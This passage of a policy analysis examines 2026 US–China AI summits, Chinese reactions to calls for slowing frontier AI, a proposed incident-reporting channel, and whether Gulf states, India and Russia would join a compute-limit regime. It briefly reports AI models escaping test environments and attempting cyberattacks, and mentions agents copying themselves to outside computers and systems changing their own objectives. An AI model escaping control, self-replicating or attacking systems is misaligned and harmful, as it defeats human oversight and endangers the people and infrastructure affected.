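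The foreign ministry's reply was milder than the commerce ministry's. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive development and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. In the remarks that Qi reports, Guo did not mention hegemony or chips, or say whether China would ever slow down. Some later accounts merge the two replies. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the foreign ministry accused the Americans of trying to preserve their supremacy, which is much closer to what the commerce ministry said.

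Nobody had offered China a mutual limit with inspections, so neither reply rejected one. Amodei proposed tightening chip controls immediately and leaving coordination with authoritarian governments until last.

State media were more hostile. Qi's article for the Global Times argues that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse any moratorium are both trying to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the paper that the slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought an overwhelming lead. Qi's argument is partly right, since both camps want to stay ahead of China, but if every American position counts as containment, no American proposal could persuade Beijing. The two policies would also affect China very differently, because only a slowdown would hold back the American models that Chinese companies are trying to catch.

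The telecom analyst Ma Jihua also predicted in Qi's article that no company would slow down. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that his company had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost". These steps were small and voluntary, and nobody in China could check them, but they are evidence against Ma's prediction.

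The Global Times also published arguments for cooperation. Chen's article quotes Chinese experts who say that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks. In Qi's article, the trade researcher Zhou Mi calls for the major economies to coordinate, saying that no country can handle the problem alone.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, gave a different reason for not slowing down. He argued that Chinese laboratories cannot yet see the risks that American ones describe, and should therefore build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). This advice serves Huawei, which sells the chips the laboratories would use, but an Oxford researcher agreed that they cannot yet see these risks. If Xu is right, Chinese opposition to slowing down might not last. Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months, so their developers could start to see similar risks during 2027.

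### Gao Wen's exception

The most detailed Chinese response came on 2 December, at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gao added that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Faisal relays these remarks from a South China Morning Post report of 3 December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) also says that China rejected the calls, but that it left room for safety measures and global cooperation.

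Gao made one exception, saying regulators could restrict systems able to exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives. China's newest safety framework describes a similar danger from self-improving AI, and Chinese and foreign scientists gave a similar warning in Beijing in 2024.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the panel, cautioned that a company might get no warning before its model exceeded its limits. Regulators following Gao's rule might then identify a dangerous system only after it had done what the rule was meant to prevent. A training cap avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the training FLOP before starting. But a cap also stops many harmless models, which is the kind of restriction Gao opposes.

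Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not a few chief executives, should set the speed of development. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Aviation regulators certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, so the comparison supports compulsory testing before release. The comparison is less helpful for a model that could escape during training or while its developer uses it internally.

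None of the three can make commitments for the government. But because Gao sits on the advisory committee, these remarks are better evidence of official thinking than an analyst's comments to a newspaper. They suggest that Beijing might accept rules for particular dangerous systems long before it would accept a general limit on computing power.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The two governments described each summit differently.

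| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Deals for American workers, farmers and industry | Agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | More communication on AI's security risks, and AI that stays under human control |

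After the Beijing summit, Guo said that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would discuss it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had presented the trip mainly as a set of "historic deals". Both governments said they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) compared their statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by the term, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity". In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation expected later meetings to manage tensions rather than resolve the core conflicts.

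In July, Reuters reported that the US and China would hold AI talks before Xi's September visit (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Chinese commentators were suspicious. Some thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow (Asia Times, 2026). The US did tighten its controls in November.

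The talks took place in New York on 20 September. The main participants were Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They had met to discuss trade, and the article mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Officials had already held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

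According to Fudan University, that earlier round followed the conventions of diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas the new arrangement relies on trade teams, which offer a stable channel because they meet often. The university expects the teams to focus on export controls and model governance. This could help a compute regime, because officials who already discuss export controls could offer chip access in return for limits on AI. But the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, issues the American chip rules. None of the three officials is an AI specialist, and negotiators may give AI little time because they also have to settle tariffs and soybeans.

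On the first full day of Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump had therefore left out part of China's position. He may have been right that Xi wasn't asking for limits, because China has talked about human control since 2023 without proposing a cap on anything.

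The announcements that followed were almost identical in substance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House version, and *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one. Both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House added that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese officials kept calling it artificial intelligence. The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks need not cover AI that surpasses humans.

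Bessent did suggest that future talks could cover more serious topics, such as how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In the same article, Guo welcomes the dialogue but says the UN should have a central role in AI governance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though China's one-page statement gave few details.

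The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ most. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention guardrails. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump lists super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

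The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could be the summit's most important result, and it would go well beyond the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covers only nuclear weapons. However, the Xinhua readout doesn't mention military decisions, and Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. A drone that picks its own target might break the first version but not the second. Without a text that both governments have published, it is unclear which version China accepted, if either.

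### The November dialogue and the incident channel

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a date, participant list or agenda for a separate November session. Officials may have met privately, or Washington may count the presidents' hour-long conversation as the November round. The New York talks remain the only session with publicly named participants, and the public knows almost nothing about what they discussed.

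The incident channel is also vague. Berkowitz notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the September summit, American models had escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the United States would have to report a similar escape to China, or whether it would have to if the models had attacked only American computers. Companies would usually learn of an incident first, so each government would need a way to make them report it quickly.

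A good model for the channel is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It is a better model than the "red telephone", the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow to which some people have compared the channel. An AI version of the agreement could start with a short list of incidents, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers or attacking another country's infrastructure.

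A channel between the two countries would also work only if China answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. A channel that either country closes whenever relations are bad would be least reliable during a crisis.

### First steps or a substitute for limits

To limit AI computing power, countries need to agree on a cap, count the chips it covers, have a way to check compliance and set consequences for cheating. The published accounts of the three summits include none of these steps. The exchange of testing practices comes closest, because inspectors would need common methods, but it doesn't require either country to test anything or share the results with the other.

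The two countries moved further apart on chips, because the US rule on remote access took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

An optimist could still see the results as the beginning of a staged plan. The path in the MIRI draft also starts with declarations and hotlines and leaves limits until later. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable and not dependent on the two leaders alone. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thinks the governments may be starting with easy subjects such as farm trade to build trust. An incident channel could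 serve the same purpose. The Cold War offers some support for this view, since the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident agreement came before the first treaty limits on nuclear missiles in 1972.

But nothing the two governments announced at the summits commits either of them to track its own chips or fund research on verification, the first-stage steps on which later limits depend. The Cold War sequence also took nine years, during which both superpowers built thousands more warheads. If AI advances as quickly as Amodei fears, a similar delay would make the eventual limits useless.

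The pessimistic interpretation is that talks are replacing limits. A dialogue lets both presidents appear responsible while their companies keep racing, and gives them an answer to anyone who demands more. Trump's statements support this view. Before the September summit, he said he expected no guardrails. In Shenzhen he praised minimum guardrails, but said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing's preference for development also supports it, though Beijing has at least mentioned human control in its official account of the talks.

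So far, the evidence favors the pessimists. The channel is worth having because it could prevent a misunderstanding, but neither president has said it should lead to limits. The United States shares responsibility for this, because it has not offered China a mutual training cap, with or without chips in return. China has therefore never had to accept or refuse one. An American president who opposes strong regulation at home would struggle to make such an offer credible, because the cap would have to bind American companies too.

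Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January. They could make the September agreement more useful without accepting any limit on AI. A joint text could define what counts as an incident, name the office in each country that must report it and require it to do so within hours. They could also publish the same sentence about military decisions in English and Chinese. If they can't agree on steps like these, a treaty with inspectors is a long way off.

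## Gulf states, India and Russia

Other countries could undermine a compute regime even if China joined it. Scher and colleagues think few would, because the two superpowers have so much influence and most governments will want to join once they understand the danger. Members would also get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that stayed out would face sanctions and, as a last resort, have their AI development suppressed. This assumes that both superpowers are very worried about superintelligence. A less worried coalition might not bother to offer these benefits or impose these penalties.

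A swing state is a country other than the US or China whose choice to join, supply or shelter others could decide whether a regime succeeds or fails. The Gulf states have money, electricity and American permission to import hundreds of thousands of AI chips. India has a large technology industry and a history of rejecting unequal treaties. Russia has nuclear weapons and has already lost most of its trade with the West.

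### What a third country can do

A country outside a regime could weaken it in four ways:

- Host chips. Its data centres could rent computing power to developers from countries that have accepted limits. Chinese companies already rent large amounts of computing power abroad.
- Pass chips on. It could import chips legally and resell them to a country that cannot buy them. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 advanced Dell AI servers to Russia in five months.
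- Supply inputs. It could provide money, energy, engineers or materials to a project elsewhere.
- Build its own frontier models. This takes chips, money and skilled researchers, so few countries could do it soon.

The first two are the most urgent because they need no local AI expertise. Even a modest cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training cap within days, regardless of where it was or who used it. Supplying money or engineers does little harm unless someone also has chips.

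### American chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest AI plans in the Gulf. It announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's visit in May 2025, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The campus will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing with American partners. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. Qatar received American approval for 300,000 advanced chips in November 2026, according to *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (Morningstar, 2026).

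The table converts the main announcements into H100-equivalents, assuming every chip matches Nvidia's GB300, which does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100.

| Country | Announcement | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | US authorisation for G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | US authorisation for Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | 88,000 |
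| Saudi Arabia | Humain's purchase plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | Programme by Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 | About 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Qatar | US approval, November 2026 | 300,000 | 750,000 |

These figures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. But they are large compared with the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. If each GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, including cooling, the full Abu Dhabi campus could run about 5.7 million H100-equivalents, more than three times that estimate.

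All of these are permissions or plans. Far fewer chips are known to have arrived, and most of those the Gulf expects probably have not. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE, or about 7,000 H100-equivalents, and had licences to ship almost three times that amount in addition. Humain's programme with Nvidia does not begin until the last quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. Nvidia said in October that the Iran conflict had not changed its plans for the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

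An American rule that took effect on 10 July lets the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other companies, including those the UAE government owns, must apply for approval. The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. By then, they must become American companies or apply again.

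According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only country in its new export category that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the category.

### G42's promises and Chinese customers

G42 won American trust partly by giving up Chinese partners. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 later sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement that gave the American and UAE governments assurances about secure and responsible AI. G42 has since developed a compliance framework, the Regulated Technology Environment, to protect American technology from unauthorised users.

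These promises show that a Gulf company will change suppliers to get American chips. They are weaker evidence that it would obey a training cap, because they mainly concern keeping technology secure and away from China. G42 could follow every rule on Chinese access and still train a model above the MIRI cap for itself or an American customer. A company that monitors its own compliance also has an interest in finding no violations, so a regime would need independent inspectors.

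Avellar and Grunewald describe two checks that would suit Gulf data centres. An exporter could ask a customer at short notice to return a few randomly chosen chips, which would be difficult if the customer had secretly resold them. Auditors could also check how much computing capacity a cloud company had provided to each customer. The second check matters more for a host, because a chip can stay in Abu Dhabi while someone in Beijing uses it. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as only moderately effective and relatively invasive.

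Chinese companies have already lost some ways of getting computing power through the Gulf. According to Mondaq, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to the UAE. That rule does not stop a Chinese developer from renting chips that G42 owns, which is why the November rule on remote access matters. Freifeld reports that earlier licences for companies like G42 were contentious partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers.

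Financial ties are harder to remove. In 2024, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, invested in Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai. China is also one of the biggest buyers of Gulf oil, so Gulf governments have good reason to avoid openly choosing between China and the United States.

### Who controls a hosted chip

Hosting gives the US government a lot of control before the chips arrive. The government can refuse a licence, remove a company from the approved list or let G42's permission expire. It can also give American companies control of the data centres. Morningstar reports that up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips in the Qatari deal will go to sites in Qatar owned by American companies. A US president could order those companies to cut off a customer within hours.

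Once the chips are in place, the Gulf state has more leverage because it controls the land, electricity and police, and can keep inspectors out. American companies with billions of dollars in local data centres would urge Washington to avoid a dispute. The UAE also has much else to offer, and the July rule cites over $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States and help during the war with Iran. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule would end debate within the administration over licences like G42's.

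Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump, and that Trump's government was now giving G42 chips without licences. Whether or not the two are connected, a host with financial ties to the president's family may find it easier to resist American demands.

The United States could still deny the Gulf newer chips. If the world's computing power doubled each year and a Gulf state received no more chips, its share would fall by three quarters in two years. Losing access is a serious threat to a country that wants to lead in AI, but it does not prevent a violation of the training cap, because the old chips would still work. G42's 35,000 GB300s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours.

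The United States is therefore giving up its best inducement early. It could have made the chips conditional on accepting international inspections, but it has asked mainly for security and distance from China. The renewal of G42's permission in April 2027 is a good opportunity for the Commerce Department to require the company to register its chips and admit inspectors if a compute regime begins. The Gulf states would probably agree, because a training cap would do limited harm to a business that mostly rents out chips to run finished models. A stock freeze would be much harder to secure, since it would cancel most of the region's plans.

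### India's chips and its fear of being cut off

India's national programme is small by comparison. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of a little over $1 billion and has brought more than 38,000 AI chips into service, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Even if each chip were as powerful as an H100, together they would equal about 2% of China's estimated stock. The chip count excludes other private data centres, so India's total is higher.

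The government rents the chips to Indian companies and researchers at a subsidised price. By August 2026, it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects and selected proposals for 20 Indian foundation models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Those chip-hours equal about ten days' use of all 38,000 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they would be enough for more than 30 training runs at the MIRI cap, so India has ample computing power to violate the cap even though it is far from the frontier.

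India might also become a host. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that companies supplying chips to the mission may sell capacity to foreign customers. In July, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised more computing capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

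All this depends on foreign suppliers, because India does not make such chips. Business Today's *India's AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) adds that India also relies on foreign software and models. The risk became clear in June 2026, when an American order cut off access to two of Anthropic's newest models. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, went to Washington to ask for reliable long-term access. "We can't have abrupt cut-offs," he said, a remark also quoted in ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026).

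India says it received a pledge that its access would continue, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026). That helps explain why it signed the Pax Silica group's San Francisco Declaration in November. The group's founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security", which is what India wants. Under a compute regime, India would have to accept that its supply might stop if it broke the rules. Chips that foreign governments could switch off would be even harder for India to accept.

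Indian officials also want equal access. In September, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). By December, he was stressing national capabilities and trusted partnerships (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). These positions are compatible because India wants the technology to be widely available but does not want to rely on other countries' goodwill to get it.

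### What India did outside the nuclear treaty

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 and more in 1998. The United States imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell civilian nuclear fuel and reactors to India, although India still refused to sign the treaty. In return, India put its civilian reactors, but not its weapons programme, under international inspection.

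India's nuclear history suggests that sanctions are unlikely to make it join an unequal agreement. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test and got much of what it wanted without accepting the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it did accept inspectors in exchange for supplies, and a similar bargain could give it chips for civilian data centres that inspectors monitor. The 2008 deal left India's weapons sites uninspected, however, and a compute regime could not safely do the same with military data centres.

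India has less bargaining power than it had over nuclear technology. It had its own reactors, uranium and scientists then, but now it has to import every advanced AI chip. Cobrapost's *Mother Of All Technologies* (2026) reports that Jaishankar has also said AI is difficult to compare with nuclear technology because it has so many uses and will affect so many people. This probably makes a bargain harder, because most countries can do without nuclear reactors, but a government that expects AI to transform health care and farming will want much more of it.

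The MIRI draft poses a particular problem for India because China, a rival with which India has a disputed border, would sit on the Executive Council from the start. Scher and colleagues would allow the Council to expand to other states with significant power or leverage over AI. But China could use its veto to keep India out, much as it has opposed Indian membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If India did get a seat with the same powers, its veto would make it harder for the Council to approve inspections. One solution would be to give India a vote on the rules but no power to block inspections.

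### Russia's few chips

Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since the United States and its allies imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The best-known Russian AI supercomputer, Yandex's Chervonenkis, dates from 2021 and has 1,592 A100s, or about 500 H100-equivalents. The 1,111 servers that Bloomberg reported were shipped from India would have added almost 9,000 H100s in five months, if each held eight. Russia may have obtained more chips in the same way, so any estimate of its total is very uncertain.

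Nine thousand H100s are not enough to compete at the frontier. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they would need almost two years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But they could reach the MIRI cap in about 1.3 days. And if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in three years the same chips could train a model as capable as the best of 2025 in about 24 days. Russia is therefore a small danger now but could become a serious one if it continued after the rest of the world stopped.

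China is Russia's obvious partner. At the start of 2025, Putin instructed the Russian government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to develop AI cooperation with China. A joint declaration by Xi and Putin in May 2026 included plans to cooperate on AI, among other subjects, according to Gulf Today (2026). Russia also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization that July. There is no clear sign that any of this has brought Russia many chips. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, so Beijing has little reason to export chips in large numbers.

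### The summit in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin could have used their three-way meeting to discuss including Russia in an AI agreement. Trump said beforehand that the outlook made him "very, very confident", according to BigGo Finance. They met for about 90 minutes on 19 November (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Their short declaration covered UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). It did not mention AI.

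Trump spoke afterwards of AI guardrails that involved only Xi. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also promised talks on nuclear risks, but Croucher notes that the talks had no date, venue or agenda.

The nuclear discussion did reveal a problem for any three-way limit on AI. China refuses to join nuclear reduction talks because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *China and Russia say they and U.S. agree on UN reforms* (2026). The United States leads China in AI computing power by about the same ratio. Russia would be much further behind in AI than China, so it could use China's argument to oppose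 a freeze on stocks of computing power.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level. Officials could use those contacts to ask what Russia would want in return for registering its chips. Asking would be more useful than another declaration and would show whether China was willing to press Russia on AI.

### Could Russia shelter Chinese computing?

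Russia has plenty of energy, a long border with China and a nuclear arsenal that would deter an attack on a secret data centre. If inspectors could visit Chinese sites but not Russian ones, a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could move chips across the border. It could then let Chinese developers use them remotely and deny knowing about the project.

The main difficulty would be getting the chips out of China unnoticed. Inspectors at Huawei's factories and at SMIC could detect missing chips by comparing production with China's register. They would be much less likely to detect chips that left China before the baseline inventory, or smuggled Nvidia chips that nobody had declared. A regime should therefore ask China to report its past exports as well as its current stock, and use satellites to watch for new Russian data centres.

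Beijing would also be taking a risk, because Russia could keep the chips, copy the models or threaten to reveal the project. China might prefer to hide a cluster at home, where it has enough remote places to do so. Russia is more likely to shelter its own small programme than a large Chinese one, but Chinese help could make the Russian programme much more capable.

### What each would cost to bring in

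| | Gulf states | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current computing power | Probably tens of thousands of H100-equivalents or more, with far more planned | More than 38,000 AI chips in the national programme, plus private data centres | Probably thousands of H100-equivalents, very uncertain |
| Dependence on US chips | Very high | Very high | High, but through smuggling |
| Ties to China | Oil sales and investment, with fewer AI ties since 2023 | Trade, but a border dispute and strategic rivalry | Close political and economic partner |
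| Likely price of joining | Continued chip supplies and permission to host | Equal rules, guaranteed access and a say in decisions | Sanctions relief and recognition as a great power |
| Damage if outside | High, as a host for other countries' developers | Moderate now, rising as its industry grows | Low now, but hard to stop |

The terms in the table are judgements based on each government's behaviour, since none has made a public offer. They also conflict with one another. Relief from sanctions for Russia would anger European governments whose help the computing limits require, above all the Dutch. Giving India a seat on the Council could lead the Gulf states and Russia to demand seats too.

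### Would others follow Washington and Beijing?

A joint US–China regime would have a good chance of bringing in the Gulf states. No other country could soon replace both American and Chinese chips, so a Gulf state that refused to join would be left with the chips it had already installed. It would also risk losing its most important security partner and one of its biggest oil customers. India would face similar pressure, but its nuclear history suggests that it would bargain for years and resist signing anything that made it look second-class. The negotiators could make it easier for India to join by setting the same training cap for every country and offering India its role in the regime before they finished the text.

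With Russia, much would depend on China. American sanctions have already cut most Russian businesses off from Western trade, so a threat of more would have limited effect, and the Associated Press reports that Trump has rejected new ones. China has far more influence because Russia relies heavily on Chinese trade and has an economy that is, according to Reuters, barely a tenth the size of China's. But Beijing has not used that influence to end the war in Ukraine, and it might use it over AI only if it was truly afraid of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues base their whole argument on the same condition.

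Their last resort, a threat to disable data centres, would be credible against the Gulf states, which have no nuclear weapons, but these states are the most likely to join voluntarily. The threat would be less credible against India and Russia, because both have nuclear weapons and an attack on either could start a nuclear war. The claim that nearly all states would follow is therefore plausible, but that would not be enough if Russia stayed out with several thousand chips and a few years to improve its algorithms.

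The claim is much weaker for a regime led by the United States alone. The Gulf states already accept American conditions in return for chips and would probably accept inspections too. India has joined Pax Silica to secure its supply, but has shown no interest in limiting its own AI. Russia would almost certainly refuse. China could also supply holdouts once Huawei had chips to spare. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output, buyers would receive 44,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the MIRI cap in about six hours. Countries that followed Washington would then be giving up training that their rivals could still do on Chinese chips, and some would probably stop following.
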